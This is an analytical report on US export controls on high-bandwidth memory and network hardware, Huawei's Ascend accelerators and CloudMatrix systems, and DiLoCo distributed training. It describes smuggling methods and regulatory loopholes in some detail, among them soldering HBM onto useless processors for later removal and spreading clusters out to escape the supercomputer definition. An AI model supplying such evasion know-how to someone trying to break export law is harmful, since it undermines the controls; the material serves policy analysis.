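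The exemption makes sense for powerful accelerators, which are already controlled, because counting their memory separately would only duplicate the licence requirement. BIS explained that it was concerned about HBM as a stand-alone product, and that the controls on a finished product were sufficient once the memory was inside it. Licensed accelerators still carry a lot of memory. About 160,000 H200s contain as much HBM as all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to build with Chinese HBM in 2026.

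A package with fast memory and a slow processor falls under neither paragraph a nor paragraph b, however much memory it has, if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 1,600 (100 teraflops at 16 bits). The 2026 limit on DRAM bandwidth doesn't close this gap, because it applies only to chips that already need a licence.

BIS foresaw a simple version of this. The note keeps HBM controlled even when the manufacturer has permanently attached it to a logic die that serves only as a control interface. A base die or a thin controller under the stack therefore doesn't make the memory exempt. The note doesn't mention a working processor that is too weak to be useful.

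### HBM on deliberately weak processors

SemiAnalysis described such a case in April 2025, in a passage reproduced in SemiWiki's *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?* CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, was supplying HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese chip design company. The packaging firm SPIL combined the memory with a cheap 16-nanometre logic die, and Faraday shipped the packages to China, where buyers could recover the memory. According to SemiAnalysis, the shipments were technically allowed because the ban covered only unpackaged HBM.

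Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Its president, Steve Wang, told the *Taipei Times* that it was impossible to recover HBM this way. By September 2025 the companies' revenues had returned to normal, so Patel and colleagues believed the trade had stopped, though they thought other smuggling might continue.

In November 2026 The Information reported that the method was still in use, now with HBM3E. According to its account, as retold in TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*, a man who runs a small chip design firm orders large quantities of HBM from Samsung and SK hynix. His firm's processors are too weak for any data centre, but they give him a reason to place the orders. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia package the memory with the processors. The packages then go to Hong Kong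 as ordinary processors, and couriers carry them across the border in luggage and cars. Workshops in Shenzhen remove the memory and throw the processors away.

A Shenzhen broker told The Information that an HBM3E stack cost about $4,000, up from a few hundred dollars a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* calculates that the six to eight stacks in an AI chip would cost $24,000 to $32,000 at that price. Many stacks don't survive removal, but the trade is still worthwhile at that price.

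The Information relied heavily on anonymous dealers. As TechRadar points out, the report gave no shipment volumes, seizures or company names, so it is much better evidence that the method exists than of its scale. SK hynix said it obeys US and South Korean export rules and has sold nothing to Huawei since 2020. Samsung and BIS had not commented publicly.

### Whether such a package escapes the control

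Both Tom's Hardware and SemiAnalysis describe the shipments as technically legal, but this is doubtful because BIS did not define "dominant function" in the rule. On the most literal engineering reading, an exporter could argue that the dominant function is processing, since the processor runs programs and the memory only supplies it with data. But nearly all of the package's value is in the memory, and the buyer never intends to switch the processor on. TechRadar concludes that it is hard to call processing the dominant function of such a package.

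Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the package is controlled only if its bandwidth density exceeds the threshold. When a stack is inside a package, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells exporters to divide the bandwidth by the area of the package. A single HBM3E stack with 1,000 GB/s in a package of 25 by 25 millimetres would have a density of only 1.6 GB/s per square millimetre, which is below the threshold. BIS may not have had processor packages in mind when it wrote this instruction, but a literal reading would let a manufacturer escape the control by making the package larger.

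The exporter's position is weaker once the memory has left the package, because it is then stand-alone HBM again and the rule also requires a licence for transfers within China. A workshop that sells the stacks to a new user would need one. Under US export law, an exporter who knows that a violation is likely to follow can be liable even if the first shipment needed no licence. If the exporter knows that the memory is for Huawei, the broader foreign direct product rule for that company can require a licence however the package is classified. The dealers' behaviour also suggests that they are not relying on a legal exemption. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if US law allowed a package into Hong Kong, it would give couriers no reason to carry the package across the border in a suitcase, though they may also be avoiding Chinese customs.

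BIS could settle the question by defining the term, for example by memory's share of the package's cost. It could also count the memory in every package, but this would affect network chips and other specialised processors that use HBM for ordinary reasons. Grunewald and Akula propose a smaller step, a red-flag warning to packaging firms about HBM that someone could easily remove later. The warning would make it harder for a firm to claim it had no reason to suspect its customer.

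### The stockpile

The largest flow of HBM into China came from ordinary sales made before companies had to comply with the control. BIS published the rule on 2 December 2024 but gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month alone. The government had signalled the control for months, and Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers, had stock available. In total, Patel and colleagues put China's purchases at 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung.

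Thirteen million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which use eight each. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had 2.8 million stacks left at the start of 2026, enough for another 280,000 910Cs, allowing for failures. The estimate assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million, or 10.4 million, and that one in five packages fails. Huawei had by then used 7.6 million stacks, including those in failed packages, to make about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs.

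Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up this stock in 2026. After that, the number of Ascend chips with HBM will depend on Chinese production and on smuggling.

### CXMT and Huawei's own memory

CXMT has advanced quickly in high-bandwidth memory. In late 2025, Zakaria placed it at HBM2, more than two generations behind the leading companies. By November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, it had supplied samples of HBM3 to Huawei and samples of HBM3E to several Chinese chip designers. It planned limited production of HBM3E by the end of the year and an expansion in 2027. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3.

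A packaging plant in Shanghai, costing at least $2.5 billion, is due by the end of 2026 with a capacity of about 30,000 units a month. If a unit is a stack, that is 360,000 stacks a year, enough for 90,000 accelerators with four stacks each. If a unit is a wafer, the capacity is many times larger and close to other forecasts of CXMT's production. A smaller company, XMC in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line since early 2024 but has not confirmed any output.

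Huawei announced in 2025 that it would offer two kinds of HBM of its own design, but did not say who would make them. It sells its current chip in two versions that use the same logic dies. The Ascend 950DT has up to 144 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth. The 950PR has up to 128 GB but only 1.6 TB/s, half the bandwidth of the older 910C.

Tom's Hardware describes the memory in Huawei's 950PR as HBM. Epoch AI doubts this because the bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies. It thinks Huawei probably used something closer to LPDDR, the memory in mobile phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Huawei intends the 950PR for reading prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating text, so using LPDDR-like memory in it would be a sensible way to save scarce HBM for the 950DT.

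### How many accelerators the memory allows

Three forecasts of what Chinese HBM alone could support in 2026 differ by more than a factor of two.

| Forecast | Main assumptions | Accelerators in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | About 2 million stacks from CXMT, eight per Ascend 910C | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| Grunewald and Akula, February 2026 | About 7 million stacks from all Chinese makers, eight per chip, 70% of packages work | About 600,000 |
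| Epoch AI, 2026 | Three quarters of CXMT's output and all of XMC's go to Huawei, four stacks of 24 GB per Ascend 950DT | 240,000, by Huawei alone |

Grunewald and Akula refer to 7 million "dies", but their result follows only if they mean stacks (7 million × 0.7 ÷ 8 is about 610,000). The chips Epoch AI forecasts would contain just under 1 million stacks, so most of the disagreement is about memory production. The reports from November 2026 describe low yields and HBM3E only about to enter limited production, which supports the lower forecasts. Even 240,000 may be too high if XMC produces nothing.

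Huawei's total output is much larger. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, in line with a target reported by *The Wall Street Journal*. Half are 950PRs without HBM. Another 430,000 are 910Cs, which use up the stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025. The rest are 950DTs, 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM.

Together, these chips would have the computing speed of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in the same year. The 950PRs would provide about 43% of the chips' combined speed. The HBM shortage has therefore limited the number of Ascend chips less than it has limited how many can generate text efficiently, a difference that a comparison in H100s doesn't show.

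The figures for smuggling are the least certain. Epoch AI estimated them by taking unusually high revenue at CoAsia and Faraday and converting it into memory at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. The Information's price for a 24 GB stack works out to about $167 per gigabyte. Part of that goes to middlemen, but if the distributors also charged much more than $15, the same revenue would represent far less memory.

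Memory is already a large part of the price of Huawei's chips. The company has reportedly raised the suggested price of the 950DT to about $37,000, and four stacks at $4,000 each would cost $16,000. Tom's Hardware also reports that Huawei has told customers to find the HBM for its next servers themselves. If so, those customers now have to deal with the shortage, and they have fewer reasons than a large manufacturer to ask where a stack came from.

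For the following years, Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis' forecast that CXMT's monthly wafer starts for HBM will rise from 30,000 at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could then produce the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026, but Nvidia's chips would have nine times as much computing speed per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times. More memory would help Huawei less than it does now, because its logic dies would increasingly be the limiting factor.

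### Does the control speed up Chinese production?

Cutting off Korean memory could also help CXMT. Huawei and other Chinese designers would prefer proven HBM from Samsung, but without that competition CXMT can sell them slower stacks made at low yields. Those sales fund the production experience it needs to improve. At $4,000 per stack, even a process that ruins three stacks out of four might be profitable. If this effect is strong enough, the control would keep HBM scarce in China for a few years but help create a permanent competitor.

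This argument fits CXMT's progress from HBM2 to samples of HBM3E in about a year, the new packaging plant, and Huawei's decision to design its own memory. But China had started work on HBM before the control existed. XMC began building its HBM line ten months earlier, and a state investment fund launched in May 2024 put $2 billion into CXMT, according to Patel and colleagues. CXMT can also pay for expansion without HBM customers. It earned $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, when prices for ordinary DRAM were very high, and its stock market prospectus listed no HBM project.

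Beijing's behaviour suggests that it considers the control harmful to China. In trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the restrictions on HBM but, according to Patel and colleagues, did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Patel and colleagues also estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with enough memory for all the logic dies China could produce. That figure depends on how many working dies SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, gets from each wafer and how much of its capacity goes to Ascend chips. But even a fifth of it would exceed all three forecasts of how many chips Chinese HBM could support in 2026.

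The control could still lose much of its effect as CXMT improves. Grunewald and Akula argue that export limits should follow the best technology China can make in large quantities, not the most advanced that US companies can make, because limits based on US technology could allow exports that ease China's shortages. By this standard, the threshold of 2 GB/s per square millimetre was well chosen in 2024, when China made almost no HBM. Once CXMT produces HBM3 in volume, keeping Korean HBM2E out of China will achieve little, but keeping out HBM3E and later generations will still matter.

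## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and the rules on network hardware

Huawei's accelerators are much slower than Nvidia's, so the company joins more of them into one machine. Its CloudMatrix 384 puts 384 Ascend 910C accelerators on a single scale-up network, more than five times as many as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 has. Connecting them takes thousands of optical transceivers and hundreds of switch chips. US rules tightly restrict accelerators and high-bandwidth memory, but an ordinary Chinese company can buy most network hardware from US suppliers without a licence, and China makes much of it itself.

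### How the 384 accelerators are connected

Huawei launched the hardware in March 2025 as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. A SuperPoD is Huawei's name for a group of servers that share one scale-up network, and CloudMatrix 384 is the version its cloud business rents out. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, describes the design.

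Each server holds eight accelerators, four general-purpose processors and seven switch chips. Twelve racks hold the 48 servers, and four more racks hold only switches. Every switch chip in a server has 16 links to the switch racks, each to a different chip there. The switch racks contain 112 chips with 48 ports each, one port for every server. Huawei would therefore need switch chips with more ports to connect more servers in the same way.

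In CloudMatrix 384, the links leaving a server can carry as much data as the processors inside it can send. Zuo and colleagues report that communicating between servers rather than within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay. Engineers using the system therefore have much less reason than DeepSeek had with its H800s to avoid tensor parallelism or limit how many servers each token is sent to.

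The table compares the CloudMatrix 384 with the GB200 NVL72. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* is the source for the Nvidia column and for the outside estimates, which are by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Link bandwidth is one-way.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Source of the Huawei figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators on one scale-up network | 384 | 72 | Huawei |
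| Racks | 16 | 1 | Huawei |
| Total computing speed, dense 16-bit | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | Huawei |
| Speed per accelerator, dense 16-bit | 780 teraflops | 2,500 teraflops | Outside estimate |
| Memory capacity | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | Outside estimate |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | Outside estimate |
| Scale-up bandwidth, total | 134 TB/s | 65 TB/s | Outside estimate |
| Scale-up bandwidth per accelerator | 350 GB/s | 900 GB/s | Outside estimate |
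| Optical transceivers | 6,912 | None on the scale-up network | Outside estimate |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | Outside estimate |

In his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, the Huawei executive Eric Xu (2025) gave the figure of 300 petaflops without stating the number format. He also said that the next generation's link bandwidth of 2 TB/s per accelerator was 2.5 times that of the 910C, which implies 800 GB/s for the 910C. If his figure adds both directions, the 910C has about 400 GB/s one-way, slightly more than the estimate.

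### The price in optics, power and scarce chips

Nvidia fits all 72 accelerators into one rack and connects them with copper cables. According to Xu, a copper cable can connect two racks at most, so a machine spread over 16 racks needs optical fibre and a transceiver at each end of every fibre.

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) estimates that the system contains 6,912 transceivers of 400 gigabits per second. Huawei's description of the network fits that speed rather than the 800 gigabits per second that Tom's Hardware reports. The 48 servers have 5,376 links to the switch racks (48 × 7 × 16). If each link carries 200 gigabits per second, a 400-gigabit transceiver serves two links, and the two ends together need 5,376 transceivers, or 14 per accelerator. This matches the paper's estimate and leaves 1,536 of the 6,912 transceivers for the scale-out network.

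In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar machine that would have joined 256 H100s, but decided not to produce it. Patel and colleagues attribute the decision to the cost, power use and unreliability of its many transceivers and two tiers of switches.

Failures are a problem because so many parts have to work at once. If 1% of the transceivers failed each year, a CloudMatrix 384 would lose one about every five days. Xu acknowledged in 2025 that optical cables were not reliable enough for large SuperPoDs. He said that for the next generation, Huawei had designed links that find a fault within hundreds of nanoseconds and switch to another path before the software detects it. He claimed this made optical connections 100 times more reliable.

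The machine also uses about 2.3 times as much power per operation as the NVL72. At the NVL72's efficiency, 300 petaflops would take about 240 kW instead of 559 kW. Tom's Hardware reports that electricity cost $56 per megawatt-hour in some parts of China in 2025. At that price, the extra power for a system running continuously would cost about $155,000 a year, or roughly $400 per accelerator, which is little compared with the price of an accelerator. Patel and colleagues conclude that China is short of chips but not of power.

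The design does not ease the shortage of logic dies and memory. A CloudMatrix 384 contains 768 logic dies and 3,072 memory stacks, while Nvidia's NVL72 contains 144 logic dies and 576 stacks. Huawei's system uses more than five times as many of each to reach 1.7 times the computing speed. Many of the dies came from TSMC, and most of the memory came from a stockpile of South Korean stacks.

### Measured performance

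Zuo and colleagues tested the system by running DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. They used separate groups of accelerators to read prompts and to generate answers. One group of 160 accelerators generated answers, with a single expert on each of its 320 logic dies, so every token had to cross the network to reach its experts.

| | Ascend 910C, tokens per second | H800, tokens per second |
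|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 6,688 | 4,026 |
| Generating text | 1,943 | 1,850 |

These figures are per accelerator. The H800 column shows the averages DeepSeek reported for its own service with real users, excluding prompt text whose results were already stored. Huawei's figures come from a benchmark with prompts of about 4,000 tokens, so the comparison probably favours Huawei. It still suggests that the 910C can run models of this kind well when the network is fast. The paper does not compare the system with a GB200 NVL72.

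When Huawei required a new token for each user in under 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second per accelerator. Each user still received more than 67 tokens per second, the upper limit DeepSeek's engineers had calculated for servers joined by 50 GB/s links. The faster network explains only part of this, because Huawei's software can also predict more than one token at a time, a technique DeepSeek's limit doesn't include.

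Training results are scarcer. In 2025 Huawei reported 30% utilization when training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend accelerators. That is within the range of the Swiss Apertus 1.5 run and below the 39% that DeepSeek reached with V3. Huawei did not present the figure as a measurement of CloudMatrix 384.

### Atlas 950: plans and deliveries

In September 2025 Xu announced a much larger successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the fourth quarter of 2026. At full size it would connect 8,192 Ascend 950DT accelerators in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres. Huawei promises 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) at 8-bit precision.

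Xu said it would train models 17 times as fast as the 384-accelerator system, at 4.91 million tokens per second, but did not name the model. It has 21 times as many accelerators, so each would train about 20% more slowly than a 910C, and the whole improvement comes from connecting more chips. This is consistent with the chips' specifications. The 950DT does 1 petaflop at 8 bits, while the efficiency figures in Zuo and colleagues' paper imply about 1.5 petaflops for the 910C.

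Deliveries are harder to establish. Huawei first displayed an Atlas 950 publicly at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, as *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (Li, 2026) had reported it would. That system had 1,024 accelerators, an eighth of the announced maximum, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*.

In September Huawei said that the Ascend 950 SuperPoD had entered "large-scale commercial use", according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). The company did not say how many systems it had delivered or how large they were. Tom's Hardware notes that Huawei's website did not list the full 8,192-accelerator version. Huawei also said that tests of the 950DT had gone well and that it expected Chinese developers to start training on it in 2027. The systems already in use may therefore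 be small or contain the 950PR, the version for processing prompts. Huawei admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand.

Customers can also rent the new chips. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives planned start dates of 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere.

Xu reported more than 300 deployments of the older system in September 2025, and a year later Huawei claimed more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all were full size, they would contain about 384,000 accelerators. That is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had made 610,000 Ascend 910Cs by the start of 2026.

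### Network hardware on the control list

The controls on advanced chips cover network hardware mainly when it ships as part of a server. For example, 4A090 requires a licence for an entire NVL72 rack, including its switches and network cards. A switch shipped on its own contains no controlled accelerator. The chips in Nvidia's NVLink switches can add up numbers as data passes through them, but their computing speed is far too low for 3A090 to apply.

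Sellers of separate equipment have to check older entries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote for computers, telecommunications and encryption. The strictest is 4A003, whose paragraph g covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of several computers through external links of more than 2 GB/s one-way. A single 400-gigabit port is 25 times as fast as that threshold. *Classification Details*, an unofficial online copy of the Commerce Control List, includes national security among the reasons for controlling 4A003, and equipment under paragraph g needs a licence for China. The *Commerce Control List* (2012) included an exception that allowed exports of this equipment for civil use, but BIS abolished it in 2020.

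Paragraph g exempts network cards, passive equipment such as cables, and internal connections such as backplanes. Exporters can argue that an Ethernet switch is for general networking and not specially designed to combine computers. An NVLink switch fits the wording better, but if it links accelerators within one rack, a seller might describe it as an exempt internal connection. Entry 4A003 also covers specially designed components of the computers it controls, which might include an NVLink switch. The list does not name scale-up switches, so an exporter who is unsure has to ask BIS for a classification.

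Most other network hardware falls under entries with only anti-terrorism controls, which require a licence for a few destinations such as Iran but not for China. The table gives the usual result for a Chinese buyer that has no military connection and is not on the Entity List. Its last column refers to the rule on supercomputers described below.

| Equipment | Entry | Licence for China | Covered by the supercomputer rule |
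|---|---|---|---|
| Server or rack with controlled accelerators, including its network parts | 4A090 or a z paragraph | Yes | Already needs a licence |
| Equipment specially designed to combine computers, above 2 GB/s per link | 4A003.g | Yes | Yes |
| Slower equipment of the same kind | 4A994 | No | Yes |
| Separate switch chip | 3A991 | No | Yes |
| Ordinary switch, network card or optical transceiver | 5A991 | No | No |
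| Switch or card with mass-market encryption | 5A992 | No | Yes |
| Switch or card with other encryption of user data | 5A002 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes |

Entry 4A994 is a catch-all for computers and related equipment that 4A001 and 4A003 leave out. *Classification Details* lists anti-terrorism as the only reason for controlling it. Entry 3A991, the lower category that covered the A800 and H800 until 2023, also includes modern switch chips because of their link bandwidth.

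Encryption can change the classification of otherwise identical equipment. A switch that encrypts only its administrators' connections normally stays in 5A991, while one that encrypts the traffic passing through it may fall under 5A002. Exporters can often ship 5A002 equipment to private companies in China under an exception for encryption products, though the exception excludes government customers for some fast network equipment.

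### The Entity List and the rule on supercomputers

Even an unlisted or lightly controlled part may need a licence because of who receives it. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so a US company needs a licence to sell it a transceiver, a cable or a screw. The same applies to several Chinese supercomputing centres and server makers. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls on foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. These controls work best against suppliers outside China. If a Chinese transceiver maker sells to Huawei, BIS has little chance of checking whether the product contains US technology.

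The second rule, section 744.23 of the export regulations, depends on how the goods will be used. It requires a licence if the seller knows that certain goods are for a supercomputer in Macau or a D:5 country. It covers construction, maintenance and repairs, as well as parts for equipment that will go into such a machine. Licence exceptions, including the one for encryption, do not apply. A related foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to many parts made abroad.

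The October 2022 rule defined a supercomputer as a computing system with a combined theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within at most 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). That is the volume of 400 racks, each 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high.

The rule covers only some parts of a supercomputer. *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists the entries it covers. The version last amended in January 2025 does not include 5A991, the entry for ordinary Ethernet switches and transceivers. A US company could therefore supply them for a Chinese supercomputer without a licence, provided the customer was not on the Entity List and the machine had no military use. The same switch with mass-market encryption would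 fall under 5A992 and could need a licence. This difference is probably an accident of how BIS chose the entries, since encryption does not make a supercomputer faster.

BIS presumes denial of licence applications for most buyers headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, but it reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made product does the same job and needs no licence under the rule. Case-by-case review could help US companies that compete with Chinese makers of network hardware.

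### When an AI cluster is a supercomputer

AI companies usually state a cluster's speed at 16 or 8 bits, but the definition doesn't cover speeds at those precisions. CloudMatrix 384 reaches 300 petaflops at 16 bits, but that doesn't show whether it reaches 200 petaflops at 32 bits. According to Zuo and colleagues, its accelerators are built for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers.

About 3,000 Nvidia H200s would meet the 32-bit threshold, the same number as for the H800. At 32 per rack, they would fill only 94 of the 400 racks in BIS's example. About 4,500 of the weaker H20, which reaches 44 teraflops at 32 bits, would also be enough. A Chinese internet company that installed its 10,000 or so H200s as one cluster in one hall would probably own a supercomputer under this definition. If a US company knew this, it would need a licence to supply equipment from the listed entries, even though BIS had already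 licensed the accelerators.

The count would be lower still if TF32 performance qualified. In this format, Nvidia's chips read 32-bit numbers but round them to 19 bits before multiplying. An H100 does 494 teraflops in TF32, so about 400 H100s would be enough. The definition refers to "single-precision" performance, which normally means full 32-bit arithmetic, but it does not mention TF32.

The definition also leaves open what counts as one system. A cluster that trains a single model clearly counts, since BIS describes supercomputers as having thousands of closely coupled cores. A data centre that rents small groups of accelerators to many customers is a less clear case, even if one network connects them all.

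An owner might also avoid the definition by spreading the machine out. The volume can include empty space between racks, so wider gaps mean less computing speed within the volume limit. Copper cables would make this difficult, but Xu says Huawei's new optical links work over more than 200 metres. The full Atlas 950 would cover 1,000 square metres, compared with about 600 in BIS's example. The rule does not specify whether a machine larger than the limit still counts if part of it is fast enough.

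A seller rarely has this information. It would need to know the type and number of accelerators, how the customer connects them and the space they take up. A switch supplier may know only the number of ports. Joining 3,000 accelerators at full speed takes about 140 switches with 64 ports each, so a single order that large should prompt questions. But if the buyer divides the order among several distributors, none of them sees the whole cluster. Transceiver orders are even less informative, because every large data centre buys transceivers by the thousand.

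The law applies if the seller knows a supercomputer is the likely destination, even if the seller isn't certain. BIS can also remove any doubt by sending the seller a letter about a particular customer, like the one it sent Nvidia about the H20, but only after officials have found the cluster themselves.

### Proposals to control network hardware

In October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped its limit on links between chips, it asked for technical solutions that would keep controlled chips from being used in large numbers to train powerful AI models. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, worked out one such design in 2024. Like the verification scheme by Scher and Thiergart, it would give an accelerator fast links only within a fixed group.

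Both ideas restrict the accelerator, which the United States already controls, and would not affect an Ascend chip that uses Huawei's own network. To hinder systems such as CloudMatrix 384, Washington would have to restrict switches, optics or their components. It could take the modest step of adding 5A991 to the supercomputer rule, which would cover plain switches and transceivers for the largest machines without restricting ordinary trade. It could go further by requiring a licence for all fast data-centre switches.

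The main objection to controlling network hardware is that China can make much of it. Patel and colleagues count domestic networking production among China's strengths. They argue that Huawei's growth depends on controls on HBM, chipmaking machines, servicing and chemicals, and they do not list network hardware. Huawei supplies its own switch chips and network protocol for CloudMatrix 384. China is particularly strong in optical transceivers. US cloud companies and Nvidia buy them from the Chinese firms InnoLight and Eoptolink, so a trade dispute over optics could delay American data centres too.

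Switch chips are a weaker point for Huawei. If each port carries 200 gigabits per second, a chip in Huawei's switch racks handles 9.6 terabits per second. Broadcom has sold a 51.2-terabit-per-second chip since 2023 and introduced one with twice that capacity in 2025. The NVL72 uses 18 switch chips for its scale-up network, while CloudMatrix 384 uses 448 (336 in the servers and 112 in the switch racks) for about twice the total bandwidth. Part of the difference comes from the second tier of switches, which a single-rack system doesn't need. Huawei can compensate for weak switch chips by using more of them, as it does with accelerators, but if the switch chips need an advanced manufacturing process, they compete with Ascend dies for scarce factory capacity.

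A licence requirement for fast switch chips would therefore affect Chinese companies that buy from Broadcom more than it would affect Huawei. It would also give those companies a reason to switch to Huawei's complete systems, which include their own network.

Most fast transceivers contain a signal processor that corrects errors from the electrical connection, and two US companies, Broadcom and Marvell, dominate that market. CloudMatrix 384 uses linear transceivers, which leave out the signal processor. This saves power and avoids a part that Washington could restrict. The fastest lasers for transceivers come mainly from US and Japanese suppliers. Xu says Huawei has redesigned its optical components and modules for the next generation, though he did not say which parts it still imports.

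Controls on these components would also be hard to target. InnoLight and Eoptolink put US signal processors and lasers into modules that they sell back to US customers. If BIS restricted shipments to both companies, it would interrupt supplies to American clusters. If it exempted parts used in modules for export, it would have to trust the manufacturers to keep the remaining parts away from Huawei.

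## Training over slow links: the DiLoCo experiments

Controls on network hardware matter less if accelerators can train one model over slow connections. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), in which separate groups of accelerators exchange data only every few dozen or few hundred training steps. By 2026 other developers had used a related method to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. That run used hundreds of times less computation than a very large cluster can perform in three months, but such methods already weaken a proposal to build limits on accelerators' links into the hardware.

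### One round of DiLoCo

The idea comes from federated learning. As *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains, this is a way to train a model on data that stays on many consumer devices because of privacy or limited bandwidth. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it to language models. Each group of accelerators has a full copy of the model and its own share of the training text. One round works as follows:

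1. All k groups start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each group trains alone for H steps with an ordinary "inner" optimizer, a variant of Adam, and ends with its own parameters θᵢ.
3. Each group calculates how far its parameters have moved: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The groups average these changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k.
5. An "outer" optimizer uses the average to update θ, and the next round begins.

The simplest outer optimizer subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the average of the groups' parameters. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also keeps a running total m of earlier changes. In its usual form, with their settings, the update is:

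new m = 0.9 × old m + Δ

new θ = θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × new m)

If a parameter starts the first round at 1.00 and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.80, plain averaging would give 0.85. Here Δ and the new m are both 0.15, so the outer optimizer sets the parameter to 0.80, further in the direction both groups moved it.

Suppose eight groups of eight H100s train a 10-billion-parameter model. At 400 teraflops per accelerator, a group needs about 10 seconds to process a batch of half a million tokens. The gradients take up 20 GB at 16 bits, and each group sends 35 GB in an all-reduce among the eight. Ordinary data parallelism requires this at every step, so each group sends 17.5 TB over 500 steps, compared with 35 GB using DiLoCo with H = 500.

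Sending 35 GB over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes 280 seconds. If the accelerators wait for each transfer, 500 steps of ordinary training take 40 hours, while DiLoCo takes 88 minutes and keeps the accelerators busy 95% of the time.

### From 150 million to 12 billion parameters

Douillard and colleagues ran their main experiment on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight groups and H = 500. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

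| Method | Computation | Training time, in steps | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism with an eightfold batch | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with eight groups | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One group, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

With the same computation and 500 times fewer exchanges, DiLoCo did slightly better than data parallelism. A single group that trained eight times as long did better still, so DiLoCo saved time but used computation less efficiently. The researchers attribute the lower efficiency to an effective batch size that is too large. Going from 8 groups to 64 multiplied the computation by eight but only reduced perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96.

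Less frequent exchanges raised perplexity only slightly in this small model. Perplexity was 2.9% higher with an exchange every 1,000 steps than with one every 50. Even when each group had a 50% chance of missing any given exchange, perplexity rose by only 2.1%.

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) studied how DiLoCo's performance changes with model size. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, they found that performance improves predictably as models grow and can match or beat that of data parallelism for the same amount of computation.

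DiLoCo reduces the total data sent, but the groups still send a whole model's worth at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) addressed this by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging them at different steps. The groups also keep training while a fragment is in transit and use the result a few steps later. In the 10-billion-parameter example, spreading the 35 GB evenly over the 5,000 seconds between exchanges would require only 7 MB/s.

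In streaming DiLoCo, a slow or broken group still holds up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets each group continue at its own pace. A central program collects fragments from the groups that are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends back the updated fragment. With eight groups, models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters did about as well on standard tests as models trained with data parallelism.

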